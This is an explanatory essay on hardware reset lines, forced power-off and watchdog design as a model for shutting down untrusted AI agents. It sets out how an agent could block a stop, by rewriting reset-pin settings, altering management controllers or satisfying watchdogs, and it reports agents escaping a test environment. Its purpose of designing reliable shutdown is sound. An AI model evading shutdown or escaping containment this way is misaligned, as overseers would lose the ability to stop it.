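# Hardware reset lines as a model for shutting down AI systems

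## What is a hardware reset line, and why can the operating system not trap it?

A hardware reset line is an electrical connection that forces a processor back to a defined starting state. Nearly every computer has one. The reset button on a desktop machine activates it, and the power circuitry keeps it active at switch-on until the supply voltage is steady. In a data centre, a technician can activate it over a network. Engineers mostly use the line to restart machines that have crashed.

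The same line is an obvious candidate for stopping an AI system that its operators no longer trust. A program can ignore a request to exit, and one with enough privileges can tamper with the operating system that would end it by force. A reset depends on neither the program nor the operating system. How much protection this gives depends on what the reset does to the machine and what the machine does next.

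### The parts of the machine

The processor is the chip that executes instructions. It keeps the values it is working on in registers, which are small stores inside the chip. One register, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next instruction. Firmware is software that the manufacturer puts in a chip on the circuit board to prepare the hardware and start the operating system. The boot path is the sequence of code, starting with the first instruction after a reset, that decides which program the machine runs. Firmware supplies the first stages of this path.

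Main memory is volatile storage, which means it needs power to keep its contents, unlike non-volatile storage such as flash memory and disks. A reset generally does not erase main memory. David, Carlyle and Campbell, in *Exploring Recovery from Operating System Lockups* (2007), built a crash-recovery system on the observation that the reset signal affects only the processor and leaves volatile memory intact.

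A watchdog timer or a management controller can operate the line without anyone standing next to the machine. A watchdog timer resets the machine unless software restarts the timer before it runs out, so a program that gets stuck in a loop and stops restarting the timer triggers a reset. In an authenticated watchdog timer, only a signed message from an outside authority can postpone the reset. A management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that can turn the main machine on or off or reset it. It works out-of-band, meaning that commands reach it by a path that does not depend on the main operating system.

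### What a learned agent consists of

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training and that acts through software tools or machinery. One example is a language model that a company runs on its own server to answer support tickets. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are stored in files on a disk. A program loads them into memory, usually on graphics processors or similar accelerators, and uses them to compute output text from input text. Stored memory, such as notes and logs of earlier sessions, lets the agent resume a task. Its tools are whatever the program lets it operate, such as a command line, a mailbox or accounts on other machines.

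The program that runs the weights is an ordinary operating system process, and an administrator can interrupt it like any other. An interruption acts on running code, so the weights and the notes, which are data, stay on the disk when the program halts. The agent's writable state is everything it can change, including its notes, firmware settings and data on other machines.

### From a request to a reset

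The mildest way to stop a process on Linux is to send it the termination signal, a request to exit that the kill command sends by default, according to the Linux guide *Signals*. Under the rules in the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, the process can accept the default action, ignore the signal, or catch it with a handler, a function that the programmer wrote for the occasion. It can also block the signal, which then stays pending until the process unblocks it. A handler lets a database, for example, finish writing its records before it exits, but nothing requires the handler to exit at all. To trap an event is to catch it and run one's own code in response, which may ignore, delay or alter the event's effect.

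A separate kill signal closes that gap because no process can catch, block or ignore it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ends the process without running any handler. This is normally enough for a program that has merely hung. As a safeguard, the signal is limited because it reaches only the processes that the sender names, so a second copy of the program, or another program whose job is to restart it, keeps running. The signal also requires a working kernel.

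Kernels do fail. David and colleagues ran Linux on an emulated machine and changed randomly chosen kernel instructions so that each jumped to itself forever. In a kernel that does not let other work pre-empt its own code, Linux's built-in software lockup detector caught fewer than 40% of the lockups, because most of them happened while the kernel had interrupts switched off. A hardware watchdog timer detected all of them. A kernel stuck in this way on its only processor does not carry out kill signals either. The experiment concerned accidental faults, so it does not show how often a kernel would fail under deliberate interference. But kill signals depend on the kernel in both cases, and a program privileged enough to alter the kernel could, without crashing anything, remove the guarantee that they work.

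The next step up is a hardware interrupt, which makes the processor suspend its current work and run a handler. Software can mask most interrupts by clearing a flag in a register, but a non-maskable interrupt, or NMI, takes effect regardless of the flag. Intel (2023), in its manual for system programmers, specifies that on an NMI the processor immediately calls handler number 2 in a table stored in memory. The operating system chooses the table's location and loads its address into a register, using an instruction that only the most privileged code can run. So the processor is certain to respond to an NMI, but whoever controls the table decides what that response is.

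According to Intel's specification, the processor blocks further non-maskable interrupts (NMIs) until it executes the return instruction that normally ends the handler, so a handler that never executes that instruction also blocks the next NMI. The specification also requires the circuit board to keep the NMI signal inactive after a reset until software has loaded a handler.

Engineers disagree about whether a watchdog timer should trigger an NMI. David and colleagues saw an advantage in this because the operating system could respond to a lockup without losing any of the information in the processor. Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, thinks the idea does not work, because a watchdog that has run out shows only that something has gone badly wrong, possibly in the processor's own logic. On some Motorola processors, for example, a crash can leave the stack pointer (the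 register that tells the processor where to save its state) at an odd-numbered address. An NMI then makes the processor save its state there, which causes a second fault, and the processor halts until a reset. The two positions differ over how much of the machine can still be trusted, but both accept that an NMI hands control to the existing software, which is useful for recovery but should be avoided in a shutdown tool.

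A reset does not pass control to any software that was running. When a circuit asserts the line (drives it to its active voltage), an Intel processor sets its registers to known values and invalidates its internal caches. The register that located the table of handlers now points to address zero. The instruction pointer no longer holds the program's place, and the processor fetches its first instruction from a fixed physical address, 16 bytes below the top of its range, where the board's designer must have put the start-up code. The ARM processors that David and colleagues used behave similarly but begin at address 0, normally the start of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. Intel also ranks events pending at the same moment in nine priority classes, with reset in the highest and the NMI in the fifth.

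The operating system cannot trap a reset because a trap needs a handler in memory and a processor that jumps to it when the event occurs. On a reset, the processor looks up no handler, and it discards both the address of the handler table and its place in the old program. The operating system's code may well still be in main memory, but nothing directs the processor to it. David and colleagues wanted Linux to resume from its old memory after a watchdog reset, so they had to modify the bootloader to jump back into the existing kernel. The kernel could not have used a handler to arrange this, because the first code on the boot path controls what runs after a reset.

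In Ganssle's account of the Clementine spacecraft, a hardware reset worked after software resets had failed. On 7 May 1994, after two months of mapping the Moon, the spacecraft's main processor locked up, probably because of a software crash, and turned on one or more thrusters that it should never have enabled. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset command then revived the processor and closed the thruster valves. Some circuit other than the hung processor must have acted on that command, since the processor's software was no longer responding. The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written a timeout to shut them off, but the timeout was also in software and hung with the rest. By the time of the reset, almost no fuel remained, and the planned flight to the asteroid Geographos had to be abandoned.

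Some signals that resemble a reset do less than this. Intel processors have a second pin, INIT#, that also sends the processor to its starting address but leaves the caches and many registers unchanged. Ganssle suspects that the watchdog in one family of Philips chips does little more than reload the instruction pointer. He also advises designers to reset every connected device along with the processor, because runaway code may have left those devices in a bad state. This matters a good deal for the support-ticket agent because its model runs mostly on accelerators, which are connected devices from the main processor's side.

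### Restarting, holding and cutting the power

The signal's effect depends on how long it lasts. A pulse asserts the line briefly and causes a restart, because the processor starts booting when the line is released. David and colleagues note that the bootloader usually doesn't distinguish a watchdog reset from an ordinary switch-on, so it loads the operating system afresh either way. If the company has set its support agent to start with the server, the agent will be answering tickets again a few minutes later.

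Holding the line asserted, rather than pulsing it, keeps the processor from executing any instructions until the line is released. If a fault or a mistaken command causes the circit to release the line, the processor starts as it would after a pulse.

Cutting the power stops the processor too, and deprives main memory of what it needs to keep its contents. Non-volatile storage is unaffected. On servers, however, "off" covers more than one condition. Dell's *Chassis control command implementation*, from a server manual, gives six options for a single management-controller command:

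| Option | What the management controller does |
|---|---|
| Soft shutdown | Imitates a press of the power button |
| Diagnostic interrupt | Sends an NMI |
| Hard reset | Resets the machine |
| Power cycle | Switches the power off and on again |
| Power down | Imitates the four-second power-off |
| Power on | Starts the machine |

A soft shutdown is also a request, since a short press of the power button normally leaves the operating system to shut itself down. A hard reset pulses the system reset signal, and openUBMC's *Chassis Control*, the documentation of an open-source project for management-controller software, describes some controllers as doing this without checking whether the machine is on. A power cycle cuts the power for at least one second and then restores it, so it also ends in a restart. The power-down option leaves the machine off. openUBMC's *Chassis Control 命令详情* (2025)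 reserves it for emergencies because it gives the operating system no chance to shut down cleanly.

Even then the machine is in a standby state called soft-off. HPE's *ipmi_power*, the reference page for a similar tool, lists an "on" command that wakes a machine from this state, so the management controller still has power and can start the machine again. Preventing a restart requires cutting the power at a switch or breaker further upstream.

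Restarting a crashed machine fixes it by running the same program afresh. Ganssle quotes a reader whose kitchen extractor fan began flashing its lights and changing speed at random. The reader switched the circuit breaker off and on, and it then worked normally. Shutting down an agent requires that its program not come back, so the machine must either not restart or start a different program.

### Three claims in one phrase

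A reset line is a non-overridable stop only if the signal arrives, execution ends, and the program does not run again. Each condition depends on a different part of the machine, and the following sections examine them in turn.

Whether the signal reaches the processor's reset pin depends on the button or controller, the wiring, and any setting that can disconnect them. If the voltage on the pin never changes, the processor's behaviour on reset does not matter.

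The strongest argument for the reset line is that it ends execution, at least for a single processor with a full reset. Lesser interventions can leave code running even when they seem to have worked. Ganssle was present when the software crashed in an industrial gauge that used a beam of gamma rays to measure the thickness of hot steel. The gauge's watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the source, but the crashed code was still executing and caused the watchdog to open the shutter again while an executive had his head in the path of the beam.

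A pulse on the reset line does not prevent the program from running again. Whether the program returns depends on the boot path and on what the agent wrote to non-volatile storage or other machines before the reset.

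## What happens inside a computer when the line is asserted?

On a typical PC, the wire from the reset button runs to the chipset, a companion chip that manages power and connects the slower devices. The chipset then generates the reset that the processor receives. Intel documents its 700-series chipset in enough detail to follow one press of the button from start to finish.

### From the button to the processor

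The button pulls down a chipset input named SYS_RESET#, where the # marks a signal that is active at low voltage. According to Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage*, the chipset can first wait 16 milliseconds to filter out the bounce of the switch contacts. It then attempts what Intel calls a "graceful" reset, and Intel's *Reset Behavior* gives the steps:

1. The chipset sends the processor a warning message.
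2. The processor finishes any outstanding memory operations, puts the memory into a safe state and sends back an acknowledgement.
3. The chipset asserts PLTRST#, the platform reset signal, which resets the host (the main processor and the parts of the board that serve it).

If no acknowledgement arrives within four seconds, the chipset performs a global reset anyway. This cycles the power and also resets the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small computer inside the chipset that runs its own firmware and that an ordinary host reset does not reset. Intel's newer chips have a similar timeout for the last step. The datasheet for the Core Series 3 processors (Intel, 2026) specifies a global reset if the PLTRST# sequence does not finish within four seconds.

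The processor can therefore delay the reset but cannot prevent it. The warning passes between chips, and no step requires the operating system to run a handler. Software may still be running during the four-second wait, and the support-ticket agent could send an email in less time than that, so any calculation of how fast the button works should include the wait.

The chipset keeps the reset asserted for 5 to 6 milliseconds, however long the button is held down. It accepts another press only after the button has been released and the machine is fully running again. A signal held on the processor's reset pin would keep the processor stopped, but the front-panel button on this platform does not connect directly to that pin, so a press can only restart the machine. The button also has no effect unless a separate signal, PCH_PWROK, indicates that the chipset's power supply is good.

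### Which triggers leave the machine off

The reset button is one of many events that can reset an Intel machine. The chipset's table of triggers has 27 rows, and only eight of them send the machine straight to S5, the soft-off state, where it stays until something wakes it. The most relevant ones compare as follows:

| Trigger | Does the chipset wait for the processor? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset button | Yes, up to four seconds | Restart |
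| Watchdog timer reaches zero twice | Yes, up to four seconds | Restart |
| Power-good signal fails while running | No | Power cycle, then restart |
| Power button held for four seconds | No | Off |
| Processor overheats (thermal trip) | No | Off |

After a thermal trip, the chipset skips the wait and starts cutting the power within a microsecond of detecting the signal. Intel's reason is that the chips around an extremely hot processor may no longer be working properly either, so a shutdown that relied on an exchange of messages might never finish. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that its operators no longer trust, because a stop that needs no reply still works when the agent is faulty or uncooperative.

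The power button gives an operator a stop of this kind. A short press on a running machine only raises an interrupt, and software typically responds by putting the machine to sleep. If the operator holds the button for four seconds, the chipset switches the machine to soft-off without needing a response from the processor or any other subsystem. This is the four-second power-off in Dell's list of management commands. Firmware can set the delay anywhere from 4 to 14 seconds. According to Intel's (2026) Core Series 3 datasheet, the machine may take another 1.3 seconds to begin shutting down. Pressing the button when the machine is already off turns it on, so an operator who presses again to make sure may undo the stop.

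Watchdog timers are less uniform. The one in the table, which Intel calls the TCO watchdog, restarts the machine. Two others, one belonging to the management engine and one to power management, switch it off, although according to the notes in the Core Series 3 datasheet, a configuration setting can make the machine power-cycle and restart instead. A designer who wants a watchdog to leave an agent stopped has to check which timer is in use and how the firmware has configured it.

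Other chips on the board can also send the chipset messages over the SMBus, a simple two-wire bus for management messages. One message causes an unconditional power-down, after which the machine stays off. Others cause a restart, with or without a power cycle.

A long press of the power button is therefore better than the reset button for stopping an agent on this platform. It doesn't wait for the processor, and the agent's program doesn't restart by itself a few minutes later.

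### The bit that decides whether a reset cuts the power

A single bit in the chipset determines whether pressing the reset button cycles the power. It is bit 3 of the register at I/O port CF9h, a hexadecimal address that software reaches with special instructions instead of ordinary memory reads and writes. If the bit is 0, SYS_RESET# resets the host and leaves the power on. If it is 1, the same press causes a full power cycle. Main memory loses power only during the full cycle.

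Intel's register reference for certain Core Ultra processors (Intel, 2026) gives the bit a default of 0 and says the power-off lasts three to five seconds. There, the bit also governs resets from the watchdog timer, whereas in the 700-series table the TCO watchdog always restarts the machine without a power cycle. The documents cover different chips, so a setting tested on one generation needs testing again on the next.

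Intel marks the bit as read-write, so software can both set and clear it. PC Engines' *Performing cold reset remotely*, a guide to restarting small network computers with AMD chips, describes tests of which software can write to an equivalent bit at the same address. On Debian 9, a version of Linux, the root user (the administrator account) could write to the port from the running system without changing the kernel. On pfSense, an operating system for firewalls, the port was inaccessible, but the root user could reach the same register through a memory address. The tests did not involve Intel hardware, but an Intel machine running the same software would probably give a similar result, because the permission came from Linux, which treats these ports alike on both makers' processors.

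An agent with root access could thus change how thorough the next reset will be, although neither value of the bit disables the button. An operator who needs the power to go off cannot rely on having set the bit at start-up, but can use a long press of the power button, which does not depend on the bit.

Even this kind of power cycle does not reset everything. PC Engines found that some registers on its boards keep their values through every type of reset except physically disconnecting the supply. The full reset through CF9h came closest because it holds the machine in soft-off long enough for most connected devices to settle, but PC Engines does not guarantee that it returns every device to a defined state.

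The boards also record what caused the last reset. The physical button sets one bit in a status register, while a software command meant to emulate the button sets a different pattern. These bits could help an investigator tell whether a person had pressed the button, but software can clear them afterwards.

### Chromebooks and BlueField cards

In Intel's design, the reset button is an input to a chip that coordinates with the processor. Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, have a circuit that acts at a lower level. Chromium's *Keyboard-Controlled Reset Circuit* describes hardware that monitors the keyboard wiring. When someone presses the power key and F3 together, the circuit sends a hard reset to the embedded controller, a small chip that handles the keyboard and controls power to the rest of the machine. Resetting that controller resets everything else. The keystroke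 takes effect without having to pass through the operating system or the embedded controller's own software.

The circuit also contains a latch that software can switch on but only a reset can switch off. The embedded controller always starts in read-only firmware, which the design treats as trusted, and normally moves on to a rewritable version. It must set the latch just before it makes that switch. The main processor reads the latch to check whether the controller is still running the read-only code. If it is, the processor can accept keystrokes as coming from a person at the keyboard and not from a remote program that has taken over the controller. The Chromebook makes this check before it lets anyone enter developer mode, which gives the user more control over the machine.

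The reset combination still ends in a normal start, so it has the same limitation as a PC's reset button. But on some Chromebooks with built-in batteries, if the user unplugs the power adapter while holding the combination for ten seconds or more, the circuit disconnects the battery, leaving the device without power.

NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card with its own Arm processor and operating system, and a management controller can send it several kinds of reset. In NVIDIA's *Reset Control*, these differ in what has to cooperate:

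| Command | Condition |
|---|---|
| Soft reset of the Arm processor | The card's operating system must be up |
| Hard reset of the whole card | Every connected server must assert its reset signal to the card |
| Forced hard reset of the whole card | None, but the user must make sure the server is ready |

The soft reset does not work if the operating system has crashed, and an operator cannot rely on it to stop the operating system itself. Several servers can share one BlueField card, and any of them can hold up a hard reset by not asserting its signal, unless the reset is forced.

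None of these commands turns the card off. After a successful shutdown, the Arm processor enters a low-power standby state, which NVIDIA describes as the final state because the processor cannot be fully powered off. A standard power query still reports that the power is on, so an operator who wants to confirm that the card has stopped has to query the state of its operating system instead.

### A remote "force off", step by step

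Most servers sit in data centres, far from the people who run them, so operators need a remote command to do what the power button does. HPE's *Server Power Off Job* documents such a command for customers who manage their servers through a web service. The default option, "Force Off", has the same effect as holding down the physical power button for five seconds. The gentler option imitates a short press, which some operating systems ignore. If the operating system does not shut down, the service uses Force Off.

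Redfish, a standard web interface for management controllers, has a matching command. The server manufacturer christmann lists its meaning as turning the unit off immediately, without a graceful shutdown. "Immediately" covers quite a few steps, though. The example here is a server whose management controller runs OpenBMC, an open-source set of management software. For the command to work, each of the following has to do its part:

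1. The operator's account and the program or service that sends the command.
2. The network connection to the management controller.
3. The management controller itself, which needs standby power and working software. A power-control program on it tracks whether the server is on, and OpenBMC's *X86 power control* requires this program either to deliver the result or to log an error.
4. An output line from the controller. In a configuration file from OpenBMC, the line is named POWER_OUT and the program asserts it for 15 seconds.
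5. The wiring that carries this signal to the chipset's power-button input.
6. The chipset, which times the press and switches the machine to soft-off.
7. The power circuitry, which shuts down the main supply voltages.
8. A power-good line back to the controller, which drops when the voltages have gone.

The 15-second pulse is longer than the 14-second maximum delay that Intel lets the firmware set, so the command should work even at the slowest setting. A remote reset uses a separate line and a half-second pulse. A graceful power-off has a timer that gives the operating system five minutes to finish.

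The server's operating system is not in the list, so the path is out-of-band. But the command still depends on the management controller's software, and the security of that controller is a separate subject.

In some servers, the controller turns off the power without imitating a button press. In OpenBMC's *Powering Off*, the controller toggles a line to a power sequencer, a device that switches off the supply voltages in the correct order, and then reads the power-good signal to detect when the sequencer has finished. As with the button-press method, the standby voltages stay on, so a remote restart remains possible.

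Problems in the wiring or chipset can prevent a shutdown even when someone presses the physical power button. In July 2021, developer Chris Chen was adapting OpenBMC to a new board with an Intel processor and found that holding the power button for more than four seconds did not turn the board off. The fan kept running and the processor's heatsink stayed hot. The controller's log showed that it had started the five-minute timer for a graceful power-off, waited, and then returned the server to its "On" state. Jason Bills, an Intel engineer, replied that a long press should force a shutdown in hardware and that the management controller only monitors it. Later in the same thread, *press the power button for a long time...*, Bills (2021) explained that the controller relies on the power-good line to detect that the server is off, and concluded that the hardware override was not working correctly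 on Chen's board.

This was one board still in development, so it doesn't indicate how often finished servers fail this way. But it does show that a shutdown Intel specifies as unconditional still depends on the board around the chip. An operator should test the forced power-off on each server model before relying on it, and should check the power-good reading afterwards to confirm that the command worked.

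### Resetting the accelerators

To stop the support-ticket agent, the reset must also reach the graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators that run its model. Cards in PCI Express slots, the standard slots for expansion cards, have a reset wire, which NVIDIA's *PCI Express Pins Description* lists as PERST#, on pin A11 of the connector. Servers sharing a BlueField card must assert this same signal before a hard reset. Boards normally drive PERST# from the platform reset, so a host reset also resets the cards.

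Software can reset a GPU without restarting the machine, but the tools for this are meant for repair. The manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line program from NVIDIA, lists a reset option that requires root access and can't be used while any application is using the GPU. An administrator would have to end the agent's program first, so the reset could only clean up after the agent had stopped.

By default, the tool performs a function-level reset, which acts on a single device function. On some platforms it can instead reset the bus that connects the card. NVIDIA does not guarantee that either will work in all cases. Some components on the card may not return to their initial state, especially if the GPU has hung. NVIDIA recommends checking each GPU afterwards and power-cycling the whole machine if any is unhealthy.

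Large models often run on several GPUs with direct links between them, so resetting one can disturb the others. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* covers the company's Instinct accelerators, which use a link called XGMI. If the reset has to take down the links, neighbouring GPUs may stop work or report errors. How far the disruption spreads depends on the GPU generation, driver, firmware and traffic at the time, so AMD tells customers not to assume that a reset will affect only the GPU they selected. This disruption is a nuisance for someone repairing one GPU but harmless for someone trying to stop a model that runs on all of them. However, it is too unpredictable to rely on for stopping the model.

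A reset may not clear the accelerator's memory. AMD requires applications to recreate everything they had on the GPU after a reset, including memory allocations and loaded code. The agent's program would have to load the model's weights again before the agent could produce another word. But losing an allocation only prevents the program from using that part of memory, and the old contents may still be there. NVIDIA says its reset clears hardware and software state, but does not specifically promise to overwrite the card's memory.

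NVIDIA's H100 provides at least one exception. It has a confidential computing mode, which protects one customer's data from others on the same hardware. Turning this mode on or off requires a function-level reset that scrubs the memory before the next customer gets the GPU. A designer who needs the weights erased from an accelerator should look for a documented scrub like this, since an ordinary host reset doesn't guarantee one.

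## What can keep the reset signal from getting through?

On Intel's platform, the chipset's reset sequence does not depend on the operating system. But the agent may be able to change settings and programs elsewhere on the signal's path, and the path is independent of the agent only if none of these can block the signal. Even on an independent path, switches and wires wear out.

### Reset pins that can become ordinary pins

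A microcontroller combines a processor, memory and connections for outside devices on one chip. Microcontrollers run motors, battery chargers and household appliances, and manage power inside larger computers. The smallest have very few pins, so some manufacturers let designers disable the reset function and use its pin for something else. Pressing a button wired to that pin still changes the pin's voltage but no longer resets the chip. At most, software reads the voltage and controls the response, as it did with the button on a robot in one of the shutdown experiments described later.

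If a setting can disable a chip's reset pin, how much this matters depends on who can change the setting. On the STM32C0, a family of inexpensive microcontrollers, the running program can change it. STMicroelectronics' *Getting started with STM32C0 MCU hardware development* (2024) lists three modes for the pin. By default, the pin accepts resets from outside and also signals resets that begin inside the chip. In the second mode, it only accepts resets. In the third, it is an ordinary input or output, and only internal sources can reset the chip, such as its watchdog timers, a software command or the return of power after a cut.

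The manufacturer's reference manuals call this setting NRST_MODE. The chip keeps it in its option bytes, a small area of non-volatile storage that it reads before running any program. *What option bytes in STM32 are, and how to use them*, by STMicroelectronics employee Montanari, shows that firmware can rewrite the option bytes while running. The demonstration uses a related chip, but Montanari notes that the steps adapt easily to any other STM32. The firmware must first unlock some registers with fixed key values, but these values are public, so they guard against accidental changes and not against a program that changes the setting on purpose.

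The change also takes effect late. The chip loads new option bytes only after a power reset or when software orders a reload, not after a pulse on the reset pin. Until then, even the registers that report the option bytes show the old values. An operator could press the reset button, see it work, and then find that it no longer works after the next power cut. A useful test of the line on these chips therefore starts with a power cycle.

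Designers can close this gap permanently. STMicroelectronics' *RDP for STM32C0* describes three levels of read protection, a feature that mainly keeps outsiders from copying the program. At level 2, the option bytes become read-only and nobody can lower the level. This is stricter than a latch because even a reset doesn't reverse it. Level 2 also ends debugging access, so engineers can no longer use it to examine a faulty unit. Because the lock preserves whatever reset mode is already set, the manufacturer has to choose the mode and apply the lock before the chip runs any untrusted software.

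Microchip's AVR microcontrollers keep the equivalent setting in fuses, which despite the name are rewritable bits of non-volatile memory. On the ATmega328PB, the RSTDISBL fuse turns the reset pin into an ordinary pin. Microchip's *8-bit AVR® Microcontrollers Fuses* explains that engineers change fuses with a programmer, a device they connect to the chip. For the tinyAVR family, Microchip's *Fuses* states that the processor can read the fuses but only an external programmer can write them. Microchip's *Fuse Low Byte*, a reference table for another AVR chip, states that once someone has set RSTDISBL, any further fuse change, including undoing that setting, requires a special high-voltage programming method.

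A program running on one of these AVR chips therefore cannot disconnect its own reset pin. But the programmer is usually a small device on a USB cable, and if it stays plugged into a computer the agent controls, the agent can rewrite the fuses.

A chip's factory setting can also keep the reset signal from getting through. On the newer AVR chip described in Microchip's *System Configuration 0*, the reset pin can serve as a reset input, an ordinary pin or a programming connection, and the factory setting is the programming connection. A stop button wired to that pin won't reset the chip unless the designer changes the fuses.

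### Controllers that the host or the network can alter

A server's management controller has its own operating system, network services and bugs. The forced power-off bypasses the host only as long as the host cannot alter the controller. Many servers have an internal channel through which the host's administrator can configure the controller or update its firmware, and an agent with root access may be able to use that channel. The controller also has a network connection, and the agent may be able to reach it over that connection if the network is poorly segmented.

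Flaws in controllers have broken this separation in practice. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-controller software, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. The flaw lets an attacker bypass authentication, the check that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, reports that it can be exploited remotely and is the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. The US government's record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, lists a deadline of 16 July 2025 for users to apply the vendor's fixes or, if there are none, to stop using the product.

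In July 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported that Lava researchers had found over 36,000 controllers on the open internet still vulnerable to a 13-year-old flaw in IPMI, a widely used protocol for controlling servers remotely. In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Its scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in the IPMI software of OpenBMC, the open-source project whose power-off command the previous section traced. Some let an attacker bypass authentication, and others let a user gain more privileges than the controller should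 allow.

A flaw of this kind is open to any program, including an AI agent, that can reach the controller and exploit it. Not every exposed controller is within an agent's reach, and operators who keep controllers on a closed network and update them promptly have far less to worry about. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how several hundred OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can break into computers in general, but not that they have attacked management controllers. Even so, operators can no longer assume that only human attackers will find the flaws.

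The host should have no network route to the controller, and the internal channel should not accept configuration changes or firmware from the host. These measures reduce the risk but still rely on the controller's software being correct. A manually operated breaker has no software to alter, but a networked power strip has the same weakness as the controller.

Even a controller built only for safety can be open to alteration. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare proposals for stopping AI with safety instrumented systems, which halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. These systems are separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that a fault in one should not disable the other. In 2017, however, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant gained remote access to an engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety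 controllers, and loaded their own software, now known as Triton, into the controllers.

The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows it. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that some controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and shut the process down safely, which led the owner to discover the intrusion. The plant had relied on a network boundary and the key switch to keep outsiders from rewriting the safety logic, and neither stopped them. An equivalent check for a server would cover every account and cable that someone could use to install new controller firmware, including those used only for maintenance.

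### Watchdogs that the suspect software can satisfy

An ordinary watchdog timer resets a system when the software crashes and fails to restart the timer in time. An agent that is running well but doing something its operators do not want keeps restarting the timer, so the reset never comes. The timer detects whether the software is running, which an operator who wants to stop an agent usually knows already.

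Chip designers have made it harder for crashed software to satisfy a watchdog by accident. Ganssle describes a Motorola processor that requires software to write two different values in turn, and "window" watchdogs from Texas Instruments and Maxim that reset the machine if the servicing signal comes too early or too late. Crashed code is unlikely to produce the right values at the right moments, but a program with enough access can copy the working code that does.

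Software can also prevent a reset by switching off the watchdog timer. Some Texas Instruments chips can lock the watchdog's registers, but software can easily unlock them. Motorola's MCF5204 accepts only one write to its watchdog settings. Ganssle likes this feature but thinks its benefit is largely lost because software can still change the address of the code that runs after a reset. The ATmega328PB has a fuse that keeps the watchdog on permanently, although software can still service the timer. Microchip recommends configuring watchdogs through fuses because they take effect before any code runs, so a corrupt program can't skip the configuration.

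Ganssle says software must never be able to reprogram the watchdog or anything the watchdog needs, and he tells designers to "assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity." He wrote this about bugs, but it is a sensible assumption about a capable agent too. Following his advice completely means no longer letting the suspect software service the watchdog, which is the purpose of an authenticated watchdog timer.

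A watchdog timer also works only if someone turns it on. The main processor of the Clementine spacecraft had a built-in watchdog timer, but according to Ganssle, the mission left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. The remaining hardware reset was a command from Earth, so it depended on controllers recognising the problem and choosing the right remedy. According to NASA, the computer problem began at 14:39 Universal Time on 7 May 1994. The runaway thrusters left the spacecraft spinning at 80 revolutions per minute, and according to a report from the National Academies Press, it had no gas left for attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way.

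The mission had warnings, since ground controllers had already needed about 16 hardware resets to revive the firmware before that day. Ganssle blames the loss on a few missing lines of watchdog code. The software team later wished it had used the watchdog but was less sure it would have helped, because a simple timer might not have caught this failure. The team's caution seems right, since runaway code can keep servicing a timer by chance, though leaving the watchdog unused meant it could not help at all.

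### How often the hardware will fail

Even if no software can interfere with the reset signal, its path can fail physically. A button contact can corrode, a connector can work loose, or a relay can stick. Safety engineers call a failure dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act, and undetected if nothing reveals it until someone tests the function or needs it.

If the wire from a PC's reset button breaks, the machine keeps running normally, and the fault shows up only when someone tries to reset it. The button signals a reset by pulling the voltage low. When the wire is broken, the voltage stays high, just as it does when nobody is pressing the button.

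The probability of failure on demand is the probability that a safety function does not work when someone calls on it, averaged over time. To estimate it, assume that undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a test every T hours finds and repairs them all. At t hours after a test, the probability that the function has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

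Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If λ is one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, an illustrative rate and not a measurement of any real server, yearly testing (T = 8,760 hours) gives a failure probability of about 0.0044, or roughly one failed stop in 230 attempts. Ten years without a test give about 0.04, or one in 23. The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the ten-year figure (0.0438 against an exact 0.0425), but this error is small compared with the uncertainty in λ. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades rarely used safety functions in tenfold steps of this probability, so testing every year instead of every ten years raises the same hardware by one full grade.

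The calculation assumes that each test covers the entire path. If a technician presses the front-panel button once a year but would use the management controller in an emergency, the test covers only the parts that both routes share. Chen's development board ignored a long press of its power button, a fault that only a real forced power-off could reveal.

The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated to when the reset is needed. This is reasonable for corrosion but doubtful for a learned agent. An agent with reasons to disable the line is most likely to have done so when its operators want to stop it, and no value of λ describes that. The formula can guide the testing of a path that is already independent, but a low result is not evidence of independence.

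### Two breakers that failed together

A second stop path should help a great deal. If the two paths fail independently and either one is enough to stop the system, the probability that both have failed by t hours after a test is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. With the same failure rate and a yearly test, the average is about 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for a single path.

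The Salem Unit 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey had a redundant shutdown mechanism. The power that held up its control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and shut the reactor down. On 25 February 1983, while the plant was starting up, the protection system sent a shutdown signal and neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down manually about 30 seconds later.

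The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the failure to a part in each breaker, the undervoltage attachment, which should open the breaker when it loses its own supply voltage. A broken wire or lost power supply would therefore cause a shutdown, but a stuck part could prevent one. Both attachments had stuck, so the assumption that the breakers would fail independently was wrong. The manual command worked because it also energised a different mechanism in the same breakers. The Commission later required plants with this design to connect the automatic signal to the second mechanism as well.

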